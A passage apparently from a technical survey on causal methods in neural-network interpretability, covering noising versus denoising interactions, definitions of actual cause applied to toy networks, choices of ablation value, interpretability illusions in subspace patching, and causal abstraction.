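The path effects in the hiker network don't add up because ducking matters only if there is a boulder. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study this kind of interaction in language models. For a single component, they compare noising with denoising:

effect by noising = effect by denoising + interaction

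The noising and denoising effects both compare the component's clean activation with its corrupted one. Noising gives the rest of the model the clean input, and denoising gives it the corrupted input. The interaction is therefore how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from one input to the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect.

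In the two small networks, the equation distinguishes two kinds of cancellation that a total effect of zero would hide. The clean input is A = 1 and the corrupted input is A = 0.

| Network | Component | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = A − B | B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hiker | H | 0 | +1 | +1 |

In the first network B always subtracts the same amount. In the second, H has no effect at all unless A is on.

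Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far changing the input moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later computation adds the two contributions, the interaction is zero.

They then ranked the attention heads in several models by noising and by denoising. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.996). For IOI sentences in the same model, with three random names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names instead, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.919. How much the interaction matters therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

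It also depends on the model. Researchers often test methods for finding circuits on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from known algorithms. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs, so a method could do well on these and still fail on a trained model.

In GPT-2 small, restoring the name mover 9.9 in the corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowers the difference by only 0.294, because the interaction is −2.281. The head therefore ranks first under denoising but twelfth under noising. The pattern reverses for nine heads that help to detect the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one does under denoising, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for them to detect.

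Denoising measures a component's effect in a different setting, with the rest of the model on the corrupted input, so the "pure" effect is not necessarily the component's true effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction rather than replacing one ranking with the other, because the interaction shows when a conclusion depends on the rest of the model.

We still can't tell from a component's interaction which other components are responsible for it. Four backup heads had negative interactions, as one might expect if the name movers made them redundant, but removing the name movers changed the effects of three of these heads by at most 0.02. Another backup head, 10.2, had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

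Groups of heads interact as well. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Whether the other 118 heads count as promoting or suppressing the right answer depends on whether the circuit is present. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, because they then favour the wrong name.

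### Circuits that leave out a cancelling pair

The usual test of a circuit, ablating everything outside it, can give a perfect score to one that omits both a promoter and its canceller. Suppose a model has three components, P₁, P₂ and P₃, which all compute the same function f of the input, and its output is

Y = P₁ + P₂ − P₃ = f(x) + f(x) − f(x) = f(x)

A circuit containing only P₁ also outputs f(x), so it matches the whole model on every input. But the other two components are active too. Removing P₂ alone makes the output 0, and removing P₃ alone doubles it. Someone who trusted the circuit would predict that neither removal would change the output.

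Zero ablation of P₂ and P₃ doesn't reveal the omission, because 0 − 0 = 0. Mean ablation doesn't either, because the two averages are equal. Causal scrubbing is a stricter method, in which the researcher replaces activations with their values on other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that this should make no difference. Its result here depends on a detail of the procedure. If P₂ and P₃ both take their values from the same other input x′, they still cancel:

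f(x) + f(x′) − f(x′) = f(x)

If they take their values from two different inputs, x′ and x″, the output is f(x) + f(x′) − f(x″), which is usually wrong. Suppose f is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. The error is then 0 half the time and 2 or −2 otherwise, so the mean squared error is 2. This is worse than always guessing 0, whose mean squared error is 1. But the positive and negative errors average to zero, so a score based on the average output would still be perfect. The researcher therefore has to compare outputs input by input.

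Drawing the values independently also breaks correlations that the model may need in order to work normally, so a low score doesn't prove that the circuit has left out a cancelling pair. A more direct check is to ablate the components outside the circuit one at a time as well as all together, which takes 118 additional ablations for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. In the example, ablating either P₂ or P₃ alone would reveal the pair, although this check could still miss a canceller that has a backup of its own.

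## Definitions of actual cause tried on a network

Ablating a unit can miss a cause that has a backup, and holding the backup fixed reveals it. A definition of actual cause (what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion) needs a rule for what we may hold fixed. Halpern and Pearl proposed the best-known definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern published a simpler "modified" version in 2015.

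### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

The definition applies to a structural causal model, a setting of its inputs, and an outcome such as "E is at least 0.5". Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, state it in three clauses. A set of variables X, with the values it actually has, is an actual cause of the outcome if

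- AC1: X really has those values and the outcome really occurs;
- AC2: there are other values for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that giving X the new values while holding W at its *actual* values stops the outcome;
- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 tests X's total effect on the outcome when W is empty, and its direct effect when W contains every other unit between X and the outcome. The researcher can also hold only some of those units fixed. X passes if changing it changes the outcome for at least one choice of W.

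The table applies the definition to four of the small networks, with "E is at least 0.5" as the outcome. For now, A, A₁, A₂ and the units in between can only be 0 or 1.

| Network | Actual values | Causes | Intervention that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing: D = ReLU(1 − 2A), E = ReLU(1 − D) | A = 1, D = 0 | A; also D | A to 0; D to 1 |
| Backup: R = ReLU(1 − 2A), E = A + R | A = 1, R = 0 | A | A to 0, holding R at 0 |
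| Overdetermination: E = min(1, A₁ + A₂) | A₁ = A₂ = 1 | A₁ and A₂ together | both to 0 |
| Threat with shield: H = A, T = ReLU(A − H), E = ReLU(1 − T) | A = H = 1, T = 0 | H; also T | H to 0; T to 1 |

Double prevention therefore counts as causation, and so does a unit's being off. The preempting cause counts as a cause, but its backup doesn't. In the last network, A stands for a boulder and H for the hiker's ducking. If we remove A, E stays at 1 whether we hold H at 1, hold T at 0 or hold nothing fixed, so the boulder isn't a cause of the hiker's survival.

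The versions disagree about overdetermination. In the modified version, only the pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". The 2001 and 2005 versions let the researcher give the variables in W values they didn't actually have. Setting A₂ to 0 makes E depend on A₁, so A₁ is a cause by itself, and so is A₂ by the same test. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads before testing the others, as the earlier versions allow, and froze the suspected backups at their intact outputs, as the modified version allows.

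A definition that allows tests with values that didn't occur can identify false causes. In a counterexample to the 2001 version, one man loads a gun that nobody fires, and another man shoots the victim with a different gun. As a network, this is E = ReLU(L + S − 1) + C, where L = 1 (the first gun is loaded), S = 0 (nobody fires it) and C = 1 (the second man shoots). If we set S to 1 and C to 0, E depends on L, so loading the unused gun counts as a cause of death. The 2005 version added safeguards. The modified version avoids the problem more directly by holding S at its actual value of 0, so L has no effect on E.

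### Real-valued outcomes and degrees of causation

Because an activation can take many values, the definition gives poor results when the outcome is an exact value. Suppose the outcome in the backup network is "E is exactly 1" instead of "E is at least 0.5". Setting R to 0.1 raises E to 1.1, so R = 0 counts as a cause of E = 1. In a language model, a slight change to almost any component changes the exact logit difference, so almost every connected unit would count as a cause. The exceptions are units like A₁, whose changes have no effect because E has reached its limit.

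The usual remedy is to make the outcome coarser. Strobel and colleagues specify an acceptance set, which contains all the output values that count as the same outcome, such as everything above a threshold or within some distance of the actual output. They treat the set as a modelling choice, and it can decide which unit is a cause. In the network with B = A and E = A − B, A and B are both 1 and E is 0. Removing A while holding B lowers E to −1, and removing B raises E to 1. A is therefore a cause of E being at least −0.5, while B is a cause of E being at most 0.5.

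We also have to limit the values the candidate cause can take. If A can be 2 in the threat-with-shield network, we can hold H at 1 and get T = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and E = 0. The boulder then counts as a cause of survival, because a bigger boulder would have killed a hiker who ducked only far enough to avoid this one. With no limit, a researcher could change a model's answer by setting an unimportant neuron to a million. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, asks how much dependence, and what kind, a cause needs when variables have more than two values, but he doesn't offer a complete answer.

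Another remedy is to let causation come in degrees. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004, which Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, summarise as

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that we must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. In the overdetermined network, A₁ matters only if we switch off A₂, so k is 1 and each unit gets ½. In the backup network, E depends on A once we hold R at its actual value, so k is 0. A gets 1 and R, which isn't a cause, gets 0. Responsibility is therefore better at telling preemption from overdetermination than Shapley values, which gave ½ to both units in both networks. It still becomes small when there are many redundant causes, so each of ten sufficient units gets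 1/10.

### Two cases with the same equations

In 2007, Hall raised a more basic objection. Two situations can have the same equations and actual values, yet people judge their causes differently. No definition that uses only equations and actual values can agree with both judgements.

We can build such a pair from the small networks by giving A an intermediate unit on each path. In the backup network, let A act on E through P = A. In the hiker network, let B = A stand for the boulder's arrival near the hiker's head, so that T = ReLU(B − H). If every unit is 0 or 1, the networks become:

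| | Backup | Boulder and hiker |
|---|---|---|
| First path | P = A | H = A |
| Second path | R = 1 − A | 1 − B = 1 − A |
| Outcome | E is on if P or R is 1 | E is on if H or 1 − B is 1 |
| Actual values | A = 1, P = 1, R = 0 | A = 1, H = 1, 1 − B = 0 |

The backup network and the hiker network are the same model with different names. In the backup network, removing A while holding R at 0 switches E off, and we want to conclude that A caused E. In the hiker network, removing A while holding B at 1 also switches E off, because the boulder still arrives and the hiker doesn't duck. So by the modified definition, the boulder did cause his survival.

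Before we added B, the definition gave the opposite answer because there was no separate unit to hold fixed. This matters for transformers because a researcher who treats the residual stream at each layer as a separate variable can remove a component's original signal while holding a later copy of it fixed.

A second pair of cases has the structure of overdetermination. Suppose no boulder falls and the hiker ducks for no reason, so A = 0 and H = 1, and H no longer depends on A. If N = 1 − A, so N = 1 here, his survival is E = min(1, N + H), the same equation as for two rocks that hit a bottle together. Most people would say each rock helped break the bottle, but not that ducking helped the hiker survive. Philosophers usually use the example of an antidote added to coffee that nobody poisoned.

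### Defaults and normality

As a repair, Hall suggested distinguishing a system's default state from departures from it. Hitchcock developed a similar proposal the same year. He defines a variable's default value as the one we would expect without information about intervening causes, and calls other values deviant. His central principle is that variables at their defaults can't by themselves give another variable a deviant value.

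Hitchcock considers the network of all variables on paths from a possible cause to the effect. He calls the network self-contained if each later variable takes its default value when its parents in the network take theirs and any parents outside it keep their actual values. He thinks that in a self-contained network, we judge something a cause exactly when the effect depends on it.

With survival as the default for the hiker, the boulder network is self-contained. Without the boulder, there is no threat, the hiker doesn't duck, and he stays alive. His survival doesn't depend on the boulder, so the boulder isn't a cause. The backup network isn't self-contained, because R switches *on* when A returns to 0. The lack of dependence there doesn't rule out A as a cause, and Hitchcock uses a more elaborate definition to show that A is one. He can therefore distinguish the two cases even though their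 equations match.

The silencing network isn't self-contained either, since D switches on when A is off. Hitchcock calls E's dependence on A "parasitic" because it exists only due to the threat from D. He leaves open whether such dependence is causation.

Halpern and Hitchcock later proposed ranking whole situations by how normal they are. The situation used to show that the effect depends on the cause must then be at least as normal as the actual one. For the two rocks, that situation is one where nobody throws, which is more normal than two people throwing at once. To show that ducking saved the man who ducked for no reason, we would have to add a falling boulder. That situation isn't at least as normal as what happened, so we can't use it.

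Both proposals need information that the equations don't contain. Hitchcock allows folk theories to supply it, and he admits that the default can depend on the level of analysis. People expect someone to stay alive unless something kills them, whereas a physiologist might regard death as the default and staying alive as an achievement. The default also depends on the story, so in the story of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is for Lazarus to remain dead.

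### What is a unit's default?

Researchers who ablate a unit face the same question when they choose its replacement value. The obvious candidates are zero, the unit's mean activation and its value on a contrasting input. We can compare them using Hitchcock's principle.

In a ReLU network without constants, zero can consistently serve as every unit's default value, because a unit whose inputs are all 0 outputs 0. But when we test one internal unit, we leave its neighbours at their actual values, which usually keep later units active. The network between two internal units will therefore rarely be self-contained, and when it isn't, Hitchcock's principle does not apply.

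Taken together, the mean values don't form a possible state of the model. In the sample used earlier for the backup network, A averaged 0.75 and R averaged 0.25, but when A is 0.75, R is ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0.

Values from a contrasting input are consistent with each other because they come from a single run. If we replace the whole input with the contrasting one, every unit takes its value from that run, so the principle holds automatically for the paths from the input to the output. It needn't hold if we replace the value of a single internal unit, because its neighbours keep their original values.

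Hitchcock also allows the default to be a variable's previous value, as with the velocity of an object in Newtonian physics. The residual stream similarly keeps its previous value unless a component writes to it, which suggests that a component's default is to write nothing. This favours zero as the default output, but a component may write almost the same vector on every input, and later components may rely on that vector.

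Yavuz found neurons like this in his first study. He gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B, and chose the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most when he set their activations to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin between the right letter and the wrong one by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons changed it by about 0%.

The chosen neurons also passed other common checks. Their effects were almost perfectly additive, and the results carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24%. Yavuz then replaced their activations with values from *other* capital questions:

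| Replacement | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |
| Value from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Value from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |

The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. A typical activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed from the neuron's average by only 0.12. Zeroing the neurons removed a steady signal that the model relied on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular city.

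These neurons don't explain why the model picked Paris over Stockholm, whichever default we choose for them. They are like the oxygen in a room where someone strikes a match. The fire depends on the oxygen, but the oxygen doesn't explain why there was a fire today and not yesterday. If the neurons' default is zero, they help explain the size of the margin. If the default is their usual value, they are already at it.

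Yavuz chose the neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which favours neurons with large, steady activations, so we can't tell from the study how common they are. In his second study, on two-step questions, he also used zeroing to choose neurons, in a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. Replacing their activations with values from other questions did about as much damage as zeroing them. Using zero therefore sometimes doesn't distort the result, but a researcher can't know this without trying another replacement.

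### The least harmful replacement

In 2024, Li and Janson proposed a principled way to choose the replacement in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways in which an ablation can harm a model. "Deletion" removes information about the input that later components need. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, so the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state it never met in training. They want to measure deletion, so they choose the constant that does the least harm on average:

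a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss when the component's output is always a

The loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. No replacement that is independent of the input has a lower average loss than the best constant. This holds even if the replacement is random, because its average loss is then an average of the losses for different constants.

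The silencing network shows the difference. Suppose A is 1 on three-quarters of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the loss is the squared error in E.

| Replacement for A | Resulting E | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.75 |
| A random input's value | 1 or 0 | 0.375 |
| Mean, 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Optimal constant, 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, the harm from losing A's information is 0.1875, and any harm above that comes from spoofing. For the median component in GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resample ablation and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. Most of the harm measured with the standard methods therefore came from the choice of replacement.

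Optimal ablation also ranked components in a similar order to patching from sentences with different names (rank correlation 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation). Li and Janson see this as support for their method, since a well-chosen second sentence should also limit spoofing. Their method has the practical advantage of not needing a second sentence.

However, optimal ablation doesn't identify actual causes. In the backup network, setting A permanently to 1 keeps E at 1 on every input. The loss is 0, so A would seem unimportant even on an occasion when it produced E. The method measures how much the model needs information from A across many inputs, and here it needs none. The best constant also needn't be a default in any ordinary sense. In the table it is 0.375, a value that A never takes.

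### Definitions that start elsewhere

Some rival definitions start with what is sufficient for the effect. In work published in 2021 and 2022, Sander Beckers built on the idea from legal theory that a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the effect. He added a comparison with what would have happened without the cause. In the overdetermined network, A₁ and A₂ are each sufficient alone, so each is a cause, whereas only the pair is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

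Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reaches almost the same verdicts by different reasoning. He argues that causal claims are useful because they help people learn and communicate a causal model. Someone who isn't sure of the model's details should also consider simpler versions of it, with some arrows removed. He defines a cause as something the effect depends on in at least one suitable simplification.

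A suitable simplification must disconnect at least one variable from a later one for each arrow it removes. It must also keep every dependence that holds in the actual situation and add as few new ones as possible. In the backup network, where variables take the values 0 and 1, we can remove the arrow from R to E. E is then 1 if A is 1, and may be 0 or 1 if A is 0. Without A, E *might* have been 0, so A is a cause.

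This explains why we should care what would happen if the backup were ignored, a question Beckers thinks most earlier work neglected. The explanation is less convincing for a trained network, because we know its equations exactly. It fits better when a researcher uses a simplified circuit to describe the network to someone else. The definition also uses only equations and actual values, so it treats both cases in Hall's pair the same way.

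Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed a test in 2021 that doesn't require imagining the cause's absence. It starts from a model that contains the equations but leaves out some facts, so that it doesn't imply the effect. Something that actually happened is a cause if adding it to such a model makes the model imply the effect. In the overdetermined network, the equation doesn't determine whether E is on when the values of A₁ and A₂ are left out. Adding A₁ = 1 makes the model imply that E is on, so A₁ is a cause, and A₂ is one for the same reason.

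In 2019, Larissa Albantakis and colleagues published an information-based measure of actual cause. It applies to networks of units with discrete states and compares one time step with the next. Roughly, it measures how much one event raises the probability of another, then checks how much of that increase remains when the event is split into parts. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are each equally likely to be on or off. Learning that E is on raises the probability that A₁ was on from ½ to ⅔, an increase of log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

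Unlike the other definitions, this one measures how strong a cause is as well as whether it is one, and it was designed for systems of interacting units. However, it treats all input states as equally likely. Most combinations of activations in a language model never occur on any text, so the result would depend heavily on states that the model is never in.

### Why one definition may not be enough

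Hall's first pair of cases shows why it is hard to find a definition that fits every intuition. An effect with a backup cause may not depend on its actual cause, so a definition has to let us hold something fixed or ignore it. But if we hold the threat fixed in the same way, the boulder, which created both the threat and the protection against it, counts as a cause of survival. A stricter rule that excludes the boulder also excludes the preempting cause, unless it uses information beyond the equations.

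In ReLU networks, we could distinguish the backup case from the hiker case with a rule that only units that are off can be held fixed. The rule would let us hold R, which is off in the backup network, but not B, which is on in the hiker network. However, the backup heads in GPT-2 small were already partly active before anyone removed the name movers, so the rule wouldn't let us hold them fixed. It would also be arbitrary for sigmoid units, where "on" and "off" can be a matter of labelling.

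*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) quotes a 2013 survey in which L. A. Paul and Hall conclude that the prospects for a simple, unified theory of causation are "dim". Vervoort and Nikolaev are more optimistic and propose a single definition that gives the intuitive causes in a large set of diagrams. They needed the definition to check chatbots' answers on 25 diagrams, which include backups, omissions and failures of transitivity.

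This shows that one definition can cover more cases than many philosophers expected. But for diagrams that Paul and Hall don't discuss, Vervoort and Nikolaev relied on their own intuitions about the right answer, so the definition's agreement with those answers is weaker evidence. They also restrict the definition to diagrams with the standard all-or-nothing rules, so it doesn't yet cover partial suppression or a sum in which two contributions cancel.

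Hitchcock suspects that no coherent concept lies behind our judgements of actual causation, and that conflicting considerations influence them. He points out that the equations and the actual values are enough to predict what will happen or to choose an intervention. We need judgements of actual causation when we assign responsibility afterwards.

### Computing actual causes

Even if researchers agreed on a definition, applying it to a large network would be difficult. Under the modified version, each variable can belong to the candidate cause, be held at its actual value or respond normally. With n variables, there are 3ⁿ ways to assign these roles. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives about 5 × 10⁶⁸ assignments, even if each head has only one alternative value.

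A cleverer search can skip many of these, but theoretical results limit what we can expect from it. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz showed in 2002 that deciding whether something is a cause under the original definition is NP-complete when all variables have two values, and harder in general. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Halpern showed that the problem is also NP-complete under the modified definition for a single variable. It is somewhat harder for a set of variables, because AC3 also requires showing that no smaller set would be enough.

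Strobel and colleagues developed a method that avoids checking every assignment separately. It leaves some variables "undecided" between being held and responding normally, then calculates the range of outputs that could result. If every output in the range preserves the outcome, the method discards all those assignments at once. If none does, it has found a cause. Otherwise it tries both options for one of the undecided variables.

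In the backup network, we set A to 0 and leave open whether R is held or responds. R is 0 if held and 1 if it responds, so E lies between 0 and 1, and we can't yet tell whether it is at least 0.5. The method therefore checks the two cases separately. If R responds, E is 1 and the outcome is preserved, but if R is held, E is 0, so A is a cause.

With a limit of 180 seconds per problem, the method found all the smallest causes in models with up to 28 variables, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ possible assignments. With 30 variables, it finished two-thirds of the problems. In 68.7% of cases, it found more than one minimal cause, so a method that stopped at the first would have given an incomplete explanation.

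These variables are features of the input, not units inside the network. In one example, a network predicts whether a loan applicant will default from five yes-or-no features, such as high income and negative cashflow. The causal model describes how the features affect one another in the world, and the trained network only converts them into a prediction. Strobel and colleagues assume someone supplies a correct model of those relationships. In a case study on a US food-assistance programme, ignoring the relationships more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were false according to their model.

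A researcher looking for causes among internal units would use the network's own equations as the causal model, and so wouldn't have to guess how the units are related. But activations aren't yes-or-no features, and even a small language model has far more than 30 units.

Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with sampling. One of their examples is a bank that refuses loans to all women and checks a man's credit score before deciding. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her credit wouldn't get her the loan, and neither would changing only her gender, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her for that. But if we change her gender while holding fixed that she hasn't failed a credit check, she gets the loan. Changing her credit makes no difference whichever facts we hold fixed, so her gender caused the rejection.

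Their method draws many random choices of what to hold fixed and averages the results, instead of looking for one choice that reveals a dependence. It ranked Alice's gender above her credit. With nothing held fixed, it ranked her credit above her gender. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when something is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

The average depends on how often the method holds each variable, a rate the analyst has to choose. Sampling can also miss a dependence that appears under only a few choices of which variables to hold, and in the worst case it needs as much computation as an exhaustive search. Redundancy makes a miss more likely. Suppose a unit has eight backups, each sufficient alone, and the method holds each one independently with probability ½. Removing the unit will matter only when all eight are held, which happens in 1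 draw out of 256.

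## Whether a network's parts are the right variables for a causal graph

Adding one variable to the boulder network made the boulder count as a cause of the hiker's survival. Any definition of actual cause therefore depends on which variables go into the graph. For a trained network, the obvious candidates are the quantities the program computes, such as the activations of neurons and the outputs of attention heads.

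The case for using a network's parts as the variables is strong, because researchers know every equation and can replace any one of them exactly. Hidden confounders aren't a problem either, since anyone with the network's weights can record anything that influences two units at once. In economics, by contrast, an unrecorded factor may influence both a supposed cause and its effect and so produce the correlation between them.

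### Determinism and conditional independence

Statisticians often infer a causal graph from conditional independence, but this doesn't work when there is no noise. Suppose A determines B and B determines C, with B = 2A and C = 3B. If each step had some noise, A and C would be correlated overall but independent among cases with the same B, while A and B would still be correlated among cases with the same C. This difference would show that B is in the middle.

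Without noise, the value of any one of the three variables determines the other two, so every pair is independent given the third. This violates the faithfulness assumption, as exact cancellation does. The data would look the same if B came first or last. On a single input, every activation is constant, so there are no correlations to measure.

Nobody needs to infer a network's graph from data. Geiger and colleagues read the arrows off the equations, and interventions confirm their direction. For example, setting B to 10 makes C 30 and leaves A unchanged. Determinism therefore rules out inferring the graph from data, but it doesn't show that the network has no graph.

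This reply applies only to variables that have their own equation in the program. Researchers often work with directions in activation space that they found afterwards, sometimes because a direction correlates with a topic or a grammatical property. They then have to decide what counts as intervening on such a direction.

### Parts of a layer

Lewis required a cause and its effect to be distinct events, but a layer's vector and a feature within it are not distinct. The layer has the feature just by having that vector, a relation that philosophers call constitution rather than causation. An experiment that changes the vector also changes the feature, so it can make constitution look like causation.

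Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the output is E = h₁. If a researcher raises the sum s = h₁ + h₂ from 4 to 6, the effect on E depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

| Held fixed | New h₁ | New h₂ | Change in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | 5 | 1 | +2 |
| h₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The difference h₁ − h₂ | 4 | 2 | +1 |

A graph that contained h₁, h₂ and s would make things worse, because nobody can change s while holding both neurons fixed.

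Geiger and colleagues solve this by replacing the whole set of variables. The sum and the difference together determine both neurons, so a researcher can translate the layer into those two variables, intervene on one, and translate back. With these variables, raising s by 2 raises E by exactly 1. Either set of variables is legitimate, as long as the two sets aren't mixed.

The solution needs a one-to-one translation between feature values and the layer's activation vector. But sparse autoencoders usually describe a layer with many more features than it has neurons, so different combinations of feature values can give the same vector. A researcher who changes one such feature still has to specify what happens to the others.

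Values raise a similar problem. Geiger and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Calling crimson the cause wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target, and crimson isn't a second cause in addition to red. Likewise, in the network of A, D and E, E is fully on whenever A is at least ½, so "A was at least ½" explains E better than "A was exactly 1".

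### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a well-defined intervention can put a layer into a state that no input produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x:

- the hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x
- the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃

Nothing reads h₁. The output does read h₂, but h₂ is 0 on every input, which makes it dormant. Only h₃ carries the signal. To patch along a direction v (a vector of length 1), a researcher changes the layer's position along v to match another run and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone:

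patched state = original state + (position of the other run along v − original position along v) × v

Suppose v points halfway between h₁ and h₂, and we patch the component along v from x = 5 into x = 1. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5, the same output as for x = 5. This makes v seem to carry the input, even though the size of the patch came from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and the patch changed the output through h₂, which never changes in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

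They found something similar in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They looked for a direction carrying the position signal, which determines which of the two names the name movers avoid. They mainly used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as desired when patched. They applied it to the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues hadn't found to contribute much.

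Patching a learned direction in the MLP layer removed 46.7% of the logit difference, although patching the whole layer increased the difference by 8%. The layer converts 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching a learned direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the logit difference, and 127.5% after the same kind of correction. The researchers concluded that the residual-stream direction was genuine and the MLP direction probably wasn't.

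Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will often have a disconnected part. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and they take this to mean that the search had found nothing.

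The second point is weaker than it looks, because a component that reliably removes half of a logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the network's answer.

Their first argument includes a calculation for the copying network, where everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject h₃'s direction, the only one that should pass.

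But the output is 1.8 because the remainder's length is less than 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling the remainder to strengthen their objection, but it brings the output back to 5. The same happens with the suspect direction, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two.

| Direction | Output after patching it | Remainder only | Remainder rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
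| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The test fails here because the network has a single output, so whatever remains after the disconnected part is removed must point along the only direction that affects that output. An MLP layer with 768 outputs doesn't have this limitation, so the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% still suggests that the direction can control GPT-2 small without being how the model normally carries the signal.

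### When a part does more than the whole

Patching a direction often has more effect than patching the entire layer, though it presumably shouldn't if the direction carries only some of what the layer transmits. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, the median score for directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) is two to three times the score for patching the whole state.

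Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching one part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the effects add up to the effect of patching the whole state, at least approximately when the changes are small. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

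Because the copying network is linear, the effects of patching along a direction and patching everything perpendicular to it add up exactly to the effect of patching all three units. Patching all three units from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output by 4. Patching along the equal mixture of h₁, h₂ and h₃ raises it by 8, from 1 to 9, and patching everything perpendicular to that mixture lowers it by 4. A training method that rewards larger effects would select the mixture over h₃.

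DAS usually rewards larger effects. In one test on movie reviews with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS learned a direction in the last state before the output, and intervening on that direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that DAS aimed to match the effect of replacing the input. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect at that last state close to its target, so most of the excess came from the objective.

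This makes whole-state patching a useful check, but it measures only net effects. In the network with B = A and E = A − B, patching A and B together never changes E, while patching A alone does. By this standard, A's whole effect would count as excess, even though A contributes to E and B cancels that contribution. A large excess is a reason to check what offsets the effect, which might be a component that really cancels it or just a direction that the search happened to combine with others.

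### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can ask whether the network as a whole follows a particular algorithm, instead of asking what one direction does. Causal abstraction makes this question precise. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if every intervention on the model has the same result as the matching intervention on the network.

We need an alignment to say which interventions match. An alignment assigns each variable in the simple model its own group of network units and a rule for translating those units' activations into the variable's values. It can leave some units out.

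A blog post from Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, keeps w = c separately, and then adds S and w. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. S is 4, w is 5 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. S is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but with S set to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
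4. Make the same swap in the network, using the unit aligned with S, and check whether the output is 14.

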